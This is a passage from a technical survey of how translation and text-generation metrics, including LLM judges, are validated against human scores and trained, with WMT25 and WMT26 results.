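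| Scores from | Penalty points | R | W | Tₕ | Tₕₘ | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Metric 1 gives the four perfect translations the same top score but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Metric 2 gives the perfect translations different scores. The two metrics have almost the same τ_b, at 0.78 and 0.77, and under the older version of τ, Metric 2 scores 1, the maximum.

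On its own, acc_eq would be unfair to metrics with decimal scores, which almost never produce exact ties. Tie calibration therefore treats two metric scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold ε. A program tries the possible thresholds for each metric and keeps the one that gives the highest acc_eq. In the two-article example, acc_eq without calibration is 5/6 for the first article and 0 for the second, an average of 0.42. With ε = 0.04, all the metric's scores for the second article count as tied, which is correct for three of the six pairs. The first article's result doesn't change, so the average rises to 0.67.

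This affected real rankings considerably. GEMBA-GPT-4 came first of 18 under τ_b, 15th under the older τ and sixth under calibrated accuracy.

Calibrated accuracy is also easy to misread. A metric that gave every translation the same score would get 0.534 on the English–German data, because so many human scores are tied, while the best metric got 0.605. The threshold depends on the data too. One that worked on the 2021 Chinese–English data did not work on the 2022 data, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues defend choosing the threshold on the test data as a way to compare metrics fairly, but a developer can't assume that the same ε separates real differences from trivial ones on other data. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) cite later work that found tie calibration unreliable, and they keep to system-level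 comparisons, where ties are rare.

### Pairwise difference Pearson

Accuracy has another weakness. It counts a mistake about a one-point difference as heavily as a mistake about a 60-point difference. Dilanni and Deutsch suggest using the differences themselves. For every pair of texts i and k with the same source j, they calculate

hᵢⱼ − hₖⱼ and mᵢⱼ − mₖⱼ

and then a single Pearson correlation over all these pairs of differences from all sources. They include each pair in both directions, so that the result doesn't depend on which system comes first. They call the measure pairwise difference Pearson (PDP).

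With only one source, PDP equals the ordinary Pearson correlation, so it is 0.85 for the first article. It stays at 0.85 when the second article is added, because the small differences there have little effect beside a gap of 60 points. The same eight summaries therefore give 0.93, 0.04, 0.67 or 0.85, depending on the measure. PDP seems the most sensible in this case, since it ignores the difference between the articles and a trivial disagreement within one of them.

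Dilanni and Deutsch tested whether this holds on real data with another sentinel metric, which scores a translation without using the source. It can detect clumsy language but not a wrong meaning, so they expected good measures to rank it low. It came sixth of 26 under calibrated accuracy and 16th under PDP. They also ranked a second and third round of human annotation as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, these came first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under calibrated accuracy. This makes calibrated accuracy at least suspicious, because it ranked several programs above people at predicting other people's scores.

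To find out why the measures differ, they built an artificial metric for each MQM error category that detected every error in that category and nothing else. PDP tended to favour the metrics for categories with heavy penalties (rank correlation 0.74, against 0.30 for calibrated accuracy), while calibrated accuracy tended to favour the metrics for common errors (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP). Many small errors can change the order of many pairs without changing the scores much.

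PDP's main technical drawback is that one extreme score can distort it, as with any Pearson correlation, though researchers can look for such scores and cap them. Another objection is that the sentinel test assumes meaning matters more than fluency. Most users of translation would probably agree, but someone who cares about style might not want a measure chosen on that basis. WMT announced that it would report agreement at both levels for 2026, but its task page left the choice of measures open.

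### Outlier systems

At system level, WMT used the Pearson correlation for years, but very bad systems could inflate it because almost any metric gives a low score to a system that produces gibberish. Suppose the four rows of the original example are the average scores of four systems. Adding a fifth system that both people and the metric score 0 raises the correlation from 0.85 to 0.95, although the metric still ranks B above A.

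Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this in WMT's 2019 data. They identified outliers from the human scores alone, using

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × MAD)

where s is a system's human score and MAD is the median distance of all the systems' scores from their median. They removed systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. They preferred medians to means and standard deviations because outliers distort those too. They also deliberately ignored the metric scores at this step, since removing systems that a metric misjudged would hide its mistakes.

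| Language pair | Metric | Correlation with all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English–German, two of the 22 systems were outliers. When these were included, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1, which compares the translation's meaning with a reference. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source, looked useful even though its scores had no relation to people's scores for the other 20 systems. Outliers can also make a metric look worse, as in Gujarati–English, where most metrics scored a bad system too high. Mathur and colleagues therefore don't recommend reporting only the correlation without outliers.

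Removing bad systems leaves fewer points, which makes the correlation less stable. The 2019 organisers found that correlations often fell when they looked only at the best systems, and they worried that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues think chance may explain much of this fall. In German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. When four systems are nearly equal, the human ranking may be partly random.

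### Comparing systems in pairs

Researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so a sensible test of a metric is how often it gets that decision right. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) ran this test on 2.3 million human judgements that Microsoft had collected to check its own translation systems. The judgements covered output from 4,380 systems. For each pair of systems evaluated together, they checked whether the difference in metric scores had the same sign as the difference in average human scores. They avoided correlations because some metrics, including the trained metric COMET, use different ranges of scores for different languages.

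Some pairs of systems were so close that the human preference between them might have been due to chance. Kocmi and colleagues tested for this and also reported accuracy on just the pairs where chance was an unlikely explanation.

| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET (% correct) | BLEU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| Human preference significant (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
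| Human preference highly significant (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2 | 94.6 |
| Significant, but not highly | 541 | 90.6 | 74.3 |

COMET beats BLEU in every row, but it's hard to say how reliable either is without knowing how close the systems are. BLEU gets 94.6% of pairs right when the difference is clear, but only 74.3% when it is moderately clear. Nearly half of the pairs had no significant human preference, so a metric's ranking of these may be right even if it differs from the human one, or may match it by chance. Leaving these pairs out, however, also leaves out the close decisions that developers often face.

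Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, keep the close pairs and compare how much confidence the metric's scores and the people's scores give that one system is better. They measure this confidence with a paired permutation test. For each source text, a program randomly either swaps the scores of the two systems' translations or leaves them in place. It then recalculates the difference between the systems' averages, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference in favour of system i is at least as large as the real one. If i is much better, random swaps will rarely produce such a difference and p will be close to 0. If i is much worse, p will be close to 1, and if the two are equal it will be about 0.5.

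Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

where pʰ comes from the human scores and pᵐ from the metric scores. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would round both p-values to 0 or 1 first. Three invented pairs show what the rounding does.

| pʰ | pᵐ | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
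| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the first row, people clearly prefer one system, but the metric shows only a slight difference in its favour. In the second, the metric shows a clear difference that people hardly see. The third metric is arguably the best of the three, but pairwise accuracy gives it no credit because its ranking differs from people's on what is practically a tie.

Rounding also makes it harder to tell metrics apart. For English–German in 2022, 21 metrics had only 11 different values of pairwise accuracy, and five metrics shared one value. SPA gave each metric a different value. Thompson and colleagues also found that SPA changed less than pairwise accuracy when they left out some of the systems, and on average it produced 31% more significant differences between metrics. SPA still depends on the size of the test set. With more texts, even small differences become significant,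 the p-values move towards 0 and 1, and SPA comes closer to pairwise accuracy.

WMT adopted SPA in 2024. In WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same values as pairwise accuracy, but separated the metrics into 20 ranks instead of 10.

These ranks come from a second significance test, between metrics. A program repeatedly swaps scores between two metrics at random and calculates the difference in their agreement with people each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. The organisers go down the list from the best metric and start a new rank whenever a metric differs significantly from one already in the current rank. Two neighbouring metrics can therefore have different ranks without differing significantly from each other.

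### Adequacy and fluency

Even a good measure of agreement can only test whether a metric detects the differences between the systems in the study. Shayegh and colleagues looked at two aspects of translation, adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning of the source) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). They calculated a separate score for each from the errors that annotators had marked in WMT's MQM data from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the dataset, one system was better in adequacy and the other in fluency. A metric that gives a single score can't match both rankings of such a pair.

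The overall MQM score adds adequacy and fluency together, but it mostly reflects adequacy because the systems' adequacy scores varied about three times as much. It ordered 96% of system pairs the same way as the adequacy score, but only 76% the same way as the fluency score. A metric that detects wrong meanings will therefore do better in validation than one that detects awkward phrasing, which gives developers in the competition a reason to build the first kind.

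Shayegh and colleagues see two possible causes. Annotators may consider adequacy errors more serious and penalise them more, or the systems in the competition may differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To isolate the second cause, the researchers calculated an F-statistic for each aspect by dividing the variation between systems by the variation among each system's texts. Doubling every adequacy penalty would increase both variations by the same factor, so heavier penalties alone wouldn't change the F-statistic. It averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, which suggests that the choice of systems does contribute.

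Shayegh and colleagues then replaced the real systems with artificial ones that differed mainly in fluency. The overall MQM score now agreed with the fluency score on 82% of pairs and with the adequacy score on 62%, although the annotators and penalties were the same. They don't claim that a balanced set is always better. If the systems people choose between in practice differ mainly in adequacy, validation may reasonably favour metrics that detect those differences. But a developer comparing systems that all get the meaning right would need to validate the metric again on systems like those.

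## How well metrics and LLM judges agree with people

The most evidence on agreement with people comes from translation, where WMT runs a yearly competition. In 2025, LLM judges ranked systems better than any other kind of metric but did poorly on single translations, where metrics that count matching characters beat them. In the latest round, in 2026, the best LLM judges led on both.

### Old metrics and new judges at WMT25

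For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues had 12 general language models score translations using the same prompt, with no worked examples or reference translation. Other entrants built more elaborate judges, such as TASER and GEMBA-v2, on top of language models. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs (of 16) that had references. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy and the segment-level figures are calibrated accuracy, so the two columns can't be compared.

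| Metric | How it scores a translation | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as judge, with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini as judge, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares its meaning with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
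| chrF | Counts short character sequences it shares with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Counts short word sequences it shares with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores, with a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained on human scores, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only sentinel | Ignores the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The segment-level column probably makes some LLM judges look worse than they are. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a text the same score, so it is right only when people also scored two translations equally. Its score of 0.193 therefore means that people tied about 19% of pairs. A metric that returned random decimal scores would get about half of the other 81% right, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below 0.40, although it ranked whole systems very well.

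This is probably because Claude 4 gave many translations of the same text identical scores, as GEMBA-GPT-4 did in the 2022 data. Tie calibration can treat close scores as ties, but it can't separate equal scores, so each of these ties counts as a mistake if people saw a difference between the translations.

Ties don't explain why chrF beat COMET-22, since both return decimal scores. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strength surprising and say it needs further analysis. They suggest several possible causes. The organisers deliberately picked texts that were hard to translate. The segments were as long as paragraphs, so there were fewer to score in each language. The competition also covered more languages than before, and translation quality varied more. Segment length could matter for COMET-22 in particular, because it was trained on ratings of WMT segments, which WMT says were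 single sentences up to 2024.

Some developers had tuned their translation systems on automatic metrics, which can make those metrics less reliable for judging the systems. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at system level, while chrF barely moved, from 0.789 to 0.786. Tuning therefore seems to account for most of the system-level gap between the two metrics. The organisers ran this check only on system rankings, and the segment-level result remains unexplained.

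Another check compared good references with weaker ones. Annotators ranked the human translation used as the reference alone at the top in five language pairs and around the middle in three others. With the weaker references, chrF's system-level figure was 0.15 lower and COMET-22's was 0.04 lower, which fits the idea that chrF depends heavily on the reference.

However, several reference-free judges did better on the three pairs with weak references, in one case by 0.20. These judges don't use the references, so the two groups of language pairs must differ in other ways. The three pairs are translations into Russian, Chinese and German, and language models have presumably been trained on much more text in these languages than in Icelandic or Estonian, which are in the other group.

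English–Italian and English–Maasai had no reference translations, as is the case for anyone translating new text. At system level, the LLM-based GEMBA-v2 and Q_MQM scored highest on these pairs, with 0.764 and 0.740, followed by TASER-Ref with 0.738. COMETKiwi-22 scored 0.517.

### LLM judges at WMT26

WMT changed several parts of the test at once for 2026. Annotators used contrastive ESA to score three translations at a time. Professional translators had written the WMT25 references from scratch, but the 2026 references were machine translations that either people had corrected or a program had selected. WMT covered 21 language pairs and asked entrants who couldn't manage all of them to prioritize eight, including Czech–Vietnamese and English–Northern Sámi.

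The results below come from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on Tencent's own translation models. Most are second-hand, quoted from the WMT26 findings paper for a selection of systems on the eight priority pairs. The first row is Tencent's judge, TransRubric, which Tencent tested on the same data outside the competition. The segment-level measure is pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), apparently calculated over translations shown on the same screen, and the system-level measure is again soft pairwise accuracy.

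| Metric | Segment level (PDP) | System level |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The strongest LLM judges had a clear lead on single translations and a much smaller one on whole systems. In *Hy-MT3*'s own results, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, did worse than chrF at both levels, although the paper claims that all LLM-based judges clearly outperformed conventional metrics. On single translations, TransRubric did only very slightly better than simply asking Gemini for a score, and on whole systems it did worse.

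The newer language models are probably better judges of single translations than those of a year earlier, but the measure also changed, so it's unclear how much they improved. PDP doesn't count a tie as a mistake, which removes the disadvantage that Claude 4 and similar judges seem to have had in 2025. chrF's system-level agreement with people also rose, from 0.789 to 0.890, although its formula didn't change. Something about the test itself, perhaps the choice of languages or systems, must have made agreement easier to reach. Recalculating the 2025 results with PDP would help separate these explanations.

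Good LLM judges may not have to be very large. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report a similar result for open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used a single prompt to ask for a score, MQM errors and a corrected translation, and the resulting system-level scores agreed with people better than traditional neural metrics did. A translation company could run such a model on its own computers, without sending confidential texts to an outside provider.

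Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten annotators who had majored in English. The annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text, and translation experts revised these scores to make a gold standard. TransRubric agreed with the gold standard on which of two translations of the same text was better in 59.9% of pairs. The average annotator agreed in 54.7%, though three of the ten did better than TransRubric. Because the gold standard was based on the annotators' own scores, it should have favoured them, if anything.

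*Hy-MT3* makes a weaker case that TransRubric is far more consistent than people. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs, compared with 15.6 for the annotators' scores. But this compares one program's variation between runs with the disagreement among ten people. A fair test would have had each person score the same translation more than once. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores are right, because a program can repeat the same mistake in every run.

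### What a difference in scores is worth

A developer usually knows only that one system scored higher than another on a metric, and must decide whether people would notice the difference. For every pair of WMT25 systems, Lavie and colleagues calculated the difference in metric scores and tested whether the difference in human scores was statistically significant. They then fitted a curve that estimates the chance of a significant human difference from the metric difference, requiring only that the chance never fall as the metric difference grows. For BLEU, the curve reached 80% at a difference of 3.0, so a developer who sees a lead of that size can be 80% confident that human scores would also favour the leading system by a statistically significant margin.

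The organisers did the same for significance in the metric's own scores. The significance test repeatedly draws random samples from the test texts and counts how often the same system wins. This shows whether the metric would probably score that system higher on other texts of the same kind.

| Metric | Difference for 80% confidence that people see a significant difference | Difference for 80% confidence that the metric's own difference is significant |
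|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose a new system scores 1.5 BLEU more than the old one. It would probably score higher on other texts too, since the gain is more than 0.87. But it would take twice that gain to be 80% confident that people would prefer the new system. Researchers have commonly treated a gain of 0.5 BLEU as a real improvement, which is below both thresholds.

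GPT-4.1 needs the largest difference in the table, but it isn't necessarily the least reliable, because the metrics use different scales and GPT-4.1 may spread its scores more widely. The thresholds also combine data from 14 language pairs and depend on how many texts the test contained, so a developer with a small test set in one language can't rely on them. Lavie and colleagues warn against using them to replace significance tests or human evaluation.

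These thresholds don't help someone decide whether to publish a single translation. WMT added a task for this in 2026, in which a program has to classify a translation as error-free or not. The organisers also entered ordinary metrics by default, and the metrics' developers had to choose the score above which a translation would count as error-free.

### Unfamiliar domains and languages

Most translation metrics are developed on WMT data, so a high correlation with human judgements there may not hold for a user with different texts. The effect of subject alone is hard to test, because if a metric agrees less with people on legal texts than on news, the annotators or the translation systems may also differ.

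Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, had the same people mark errors in the output of the same six systems for each of three language pairs, first in news and then in two technical domains new to the metrics. Most of the metrics' apparent robustness to the new domains disappeared when the researchers took disagreement between annotators into account, although segment-level agreement had been as high as 0.69. In chemistry, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83 on a scale where people reached 0.96.

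Such a gap can stay hidden because agreement between people limits how well a metric can correlate with them. For example, a metric might correlate at 0.6 with people on both news and chemistry, while people correlate with each other at 0.5 on news and 0.9 on chemistry. On news, 0.6 is close to the best any metric could achieve, about 0.71 by the square-root rule for a single annotator. On chemistry the limit is about 0.95, so the metric misses a lot that people can see. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement between people next to the metric's agreement with them.

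Averaging scores across languages causes a different problem. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built artificial translations of controlled quality in several languages and scored them with nine metrics. It found that the metrics' scores depended on the language as well as the quality, and averages over languages didn't match human judgement. For example, a metric might give equally good translations 0.85 in one language and 0.75 in another. A developer who sees 0.80 in both might spend time improving the wrong one. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that they have similar distributions in every language.

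Lavie and colleagues expect trained metrics to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages (those with little available text), because such translations tended to be worse in the training data. The language could serve as a rough guide to quality when nothing else is known, but relying on it would penalise a system that translates such a language well.

Metrics can also miss a translation into the wrong language. At WMT25, besides the Modern Standard Arabic and the Latin-script Serbian, some systems wrote a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The automatic metrics that the organisers used to choose systems for human evaluation gave no strong sign of these problems.

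Lavie and colleagues then tested whether metrics could find "catastrophic" translations, defined as those an annotator scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they picked the cut-off score that worked best on this data, so the results are optimistic. They also tested a second annotator's scores in the same way. The table gives F1 in percent, which is 100 when a metric flags every catastrophic translation and no others.

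| Translation from English into | Second annotator | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | COMET-22 | chrF | Source-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 77 | 84 | 79 | 80 | 76 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 30 | 36 | 18 |
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 74 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 49 | 54 | 44 | 41 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

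The F1 scores for Egyptian Arabic look good only because so many translations failed. If 61% of translations are catastrophic, flagging every translation as catastrophic gives an F1 of 76. Many metrics scored exactly 76, as did the sentinel, which doesn't use the translation as input. COMET-22 scored 79, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

In Serbian, chrF did particularly badly. Because it compares characters, it certainly gives a translation in the wrong alphabet a low score, but it may also give a low score to an acceptable Cyrillic translation that uses different words from the reference. The LLM judges came much closer to the second annotator in Serbian, and did slightly better than the second annotator in Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language wasn't the main problem. The second annotator reached only 13 in Russian, so people didn't agree on which translations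 were catastrophic either.

### Dialogue, summaries and open-ended answers

BLEU spread from translation to other kinds of text without much evidence that it worked there. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to check translation systems during development, but not to evaluate other kinds of text, judge individual texts or test scientific hypotheses.

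Metrics that count shared words were an especially poor fit for dialogue, where two good replies may have no words in common. Asked about plans for the evening, one person might say "Nothing yet" and another "I'm seeing my sister". *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared people's ratings of chatbot replies with BLEU, ROUGE and several metrics based on word meanings. The metrics correlated very weakly with the ratings for Twitter conversations, and not at all for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

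For *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues took 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles and had three experts and five crowd workers rate each one for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The metrics tended to agree with the experts least on coherence. That makes sense for a metric like ROUGE, which compares short word sequences, because shuffling a summary's sentences leaves almost all of those sequences intact.

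Modern summaries are mostly coherent, and researchers worry more about claims that the article doesn't support. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that detect such claims, including LLM judges, and even the best was only about 50% accurate. However, the dataset concentrates on summaries on which well-known detectors had disagreed, so this figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries. The result does suggest that combining several detectors won't settle the cases that most need a person.

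LLM judges can score open-ended answers without a reference answer, which earlier metrics mostly couldn't do. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Human experts and GPT-4 compared answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 chose the same answer as an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

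A judge can agree with human experts more often than the experts agree with each other without being better than they are. By the calculation used earlier for the InstructGPT labellers, 81% agreement between experts means that each one picks the generally preferred answer about 89% of the time. A judge that always picked that answer would therefore agree with a single expert about 89% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% was close to the limit but below it.

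Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. Some judges preferred long answers even when the extra text only repeated earlier text. GPT-4 also misgraded math problems that it could solve on its own, because the answers it was grading misled it. It made considerably fewer mistakes when asked to solve the problem first.

Later studies tested whether this level of agreement holds more widely. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues ran 11 language models on 20 datasets with human judgements, including dialogue, summaries and translations. The models were reliable on some tasks, but their agreement with people varied greatly depending on which property they judged, how expert the human annotators were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A developer therefore can't take a judge's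 agreement with people on chat answers as evidence that it will agree with them on medical summaries.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with people who had labelled 1,200 language model answers as correct or incorrect. Judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves, even if their overall agreement with people was high. A small model given correct answers written by people agreed with annotators better than a much stronger model given machine-written answers. Newer models can answer more questions, so they should misjudge answers for this reason less often. But the problem is most likely to occur on hard questions, where people most need help with judging.

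### What researchers report

Researchers often choose a metric without showing evidence that it agrees with people on their kind of text. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed how papers used metrics and what reasons they gave. They found papers that used metrics unsuited to the task, left out details of how the scores were calculated, or didn't report correlations with human judgements.

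Translation researchers often ignored the many available results on how well metrics agree with human judgements. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that they increasingly relied on differences in BLEU alone, without significance tests or human evaluation. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU. Researchers may have kept using BLEU partly because other papers reported it and they needed comparable scores.

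Knowing a metric's name isn't always enough to know how a score was calculated. BLEU counts words, so its score depends on how a program splits a text into words, and Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between them. Lavie and colleagues used a different splitting program for each of these languages and for Korean, and published the exact settings. For some entries in their competition, however, they had to guess whether the metric used the reference, because its developers hadn't made this clear. In 2026, WMT required every submission to include a questionnaire about what each metric was and what resources it used.

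## Training a metric to predict human scores

Trained metrics such as COMET-22 differ in their inputs and in the human judgements they learn from, but most developers build them in the same steps.

### From ratings to predictions

In *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), each training example consists of a reference, a model's output, and a human rating y of the output. An encoder, a kind of language model, turns the two texts into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder is BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of unrated text, so its vectors carry a lot of information about what words mean in context. This earlier training matters because there are often only a few thousand ratings, far too few to learn a language from.

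One of BERT's vectors, v, represents the reference and the output together. A regression head, which is a small calculation on top of the encoder, turns it into a predicted score:

ŷ = W·v + b

W contains one weight for each number in v, and b is a constant. The squared-error loss measures how far the predictions for N examples are from the human ratings:

L = (1/N) × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Training makes this loss smaller in many small updates. In each update, a program works out for every weight, in the head and in the encoder, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a half-trained metric scores the four summaries, and one update changes its predictions like this:

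| Summary | Human score | Prediction before | Squared error before | Prediction after | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 400 | 73 | 289 |
| B | 70 | 74 | 16 | 75 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 4 | 58 | 4 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 400 | 47 | 289 |

The loss falls from 205 to about 152. A and D have the largest errors, so they determine most of the update. The prediction for B gets slightly worse, because B's vector resembles A's and the same weights produce both scores. The metric still ranks B above A. Squared error measures only the distance from the human scores, not the order, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

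The developer then tests the metric on texts it was not trained on, usually from a later year. Setting aside a random part of the data would be too easy a test, because the same translation systems would appear in both parts. Sellam and colleagues point out that systems improve over time, so a metric trained on 2015 ratings may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

Developers can also use later data to decide which version of a metric to keep. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained Google's metric on ratings up to 2023, used the 2024 ratings to choose between saved versions, and entered the chosen version in WMT25. Their 2024 figures may be slightly too favourable because they picked the version that did well on that year's ratings.

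### Synthetic examples in BLEURT

Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 rated examples to train on for their test on WMT's 2017 data. So few ratings can't cover all the ways a text can go wrong, and a metric may score an unfamiliar kind of error almost arbitrarily. The team therefore gave BERT an extra round of training before it learned from the ratings.

BLEURT's training began with 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia, which a program altered to produce 6.5 million pairs of an original and a changed version. The program replaced some words with BERT's own guesses, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words at random. Nobody rated these pairs, so programs calculated nine signals for each one, including its BLEU and ROUGE scores and whether one sentence logically follows from the other, and BERT learned to predict them. BLEURT therefore learned to imitate the metrics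 it was meant to improve on before it was trained on human ratings.

This table shows the average Pearson correlation with human ratings on the 2017 data, for translations from seven languages into English.

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU, calculated for each sentence | 0.475 |
| BERTscore, which compares BERT's vectors without using ratings | 0.732 |
| BLEURT without the synthetic examples | 0.792 |
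| BLEURT | 0.818 |

Most of the gain over BLEU came from using BERT, and the ratings and synthetic examples each added less. The synthetic examples helped more when Sellam and colleagues used a smaller version of BERT, where they raised the correlation from 0.758 to 0.802.

### COMET, xCOMET and MetricX-25

BLEURT compares the output only with a reference, so it can't detect when the reference is wrong or leaves something out. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) added the source text as an input. It trained three versions, each on a different kind of human judgement: direct assessment scores, MQM scores, and the amount of editing a person needed to correct the translation.

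*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) explains the structure of COMET. A single multilingual encoder processes the source, the output and the reference. A pooling step combines each text's token vectors into one vector, and a small neural network calculates the score from the three vectors. Developers can train COMET on rankings instead of scores.

A metric that takes the source as input may make little use of it. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced each source with one from an unrelated example. COMET's scores hardly changed, and their correlation with the original scores was always at least 0.979. For MetricX, the correlation fell as low as 0.42. COMET evidently relies mostly on the reference, so a bad reference could still distort its scores.

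A user also can't see from a single score what is wrong with a translation. xCOMET, a later metric from the COMET family, predicts a score by regression and also marks errors as minor, major or critical. It marks the errors by classifying each token of the translation.

xCOMET's error marks are much less reliable than a person's. *In the Blind* compares them with human marks on 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25, using the translation of each paragraph that people had scored highest. xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for people. Some of the extra marks may be real errors, since Popov and colleagues' in-house annotators found about five times as many errors as WMT's original annotators had. But in the paragraphs where people had marked something, xCOMET found only 46% of the human marks, and only 20% of its own marks overlapped a human mark. The number of errors xCOMET marked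 was also only weakly correlated with the human scores, at −0.14, compared with −0.69 for the number that people marked.

Juraska and colleagues took a different approach to this task with GemSpanEval, which uses a language model to list the errors it finds. A program then has to locate each error in the translation, which is difficult when the error is a comma or a short word that occurs several times. This was true of 21% of the errors in the 2024 English–German data, so the model also learned to write down the neighbouring words. GemSpanEval did about as well as xCOMET.

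To predict scores, Google's team built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3 12B, a general language model with 12 billion parameters. They turned the text-generating model into an encoder, averaged its token vectors, and added a regression head. The main difficulty was that people had scored translations in different ways over the years. WMT has direct assessment scores, mostly from non-experts, for nearly 50 language pairs, but it has MQM scores from professional translators for only a few.

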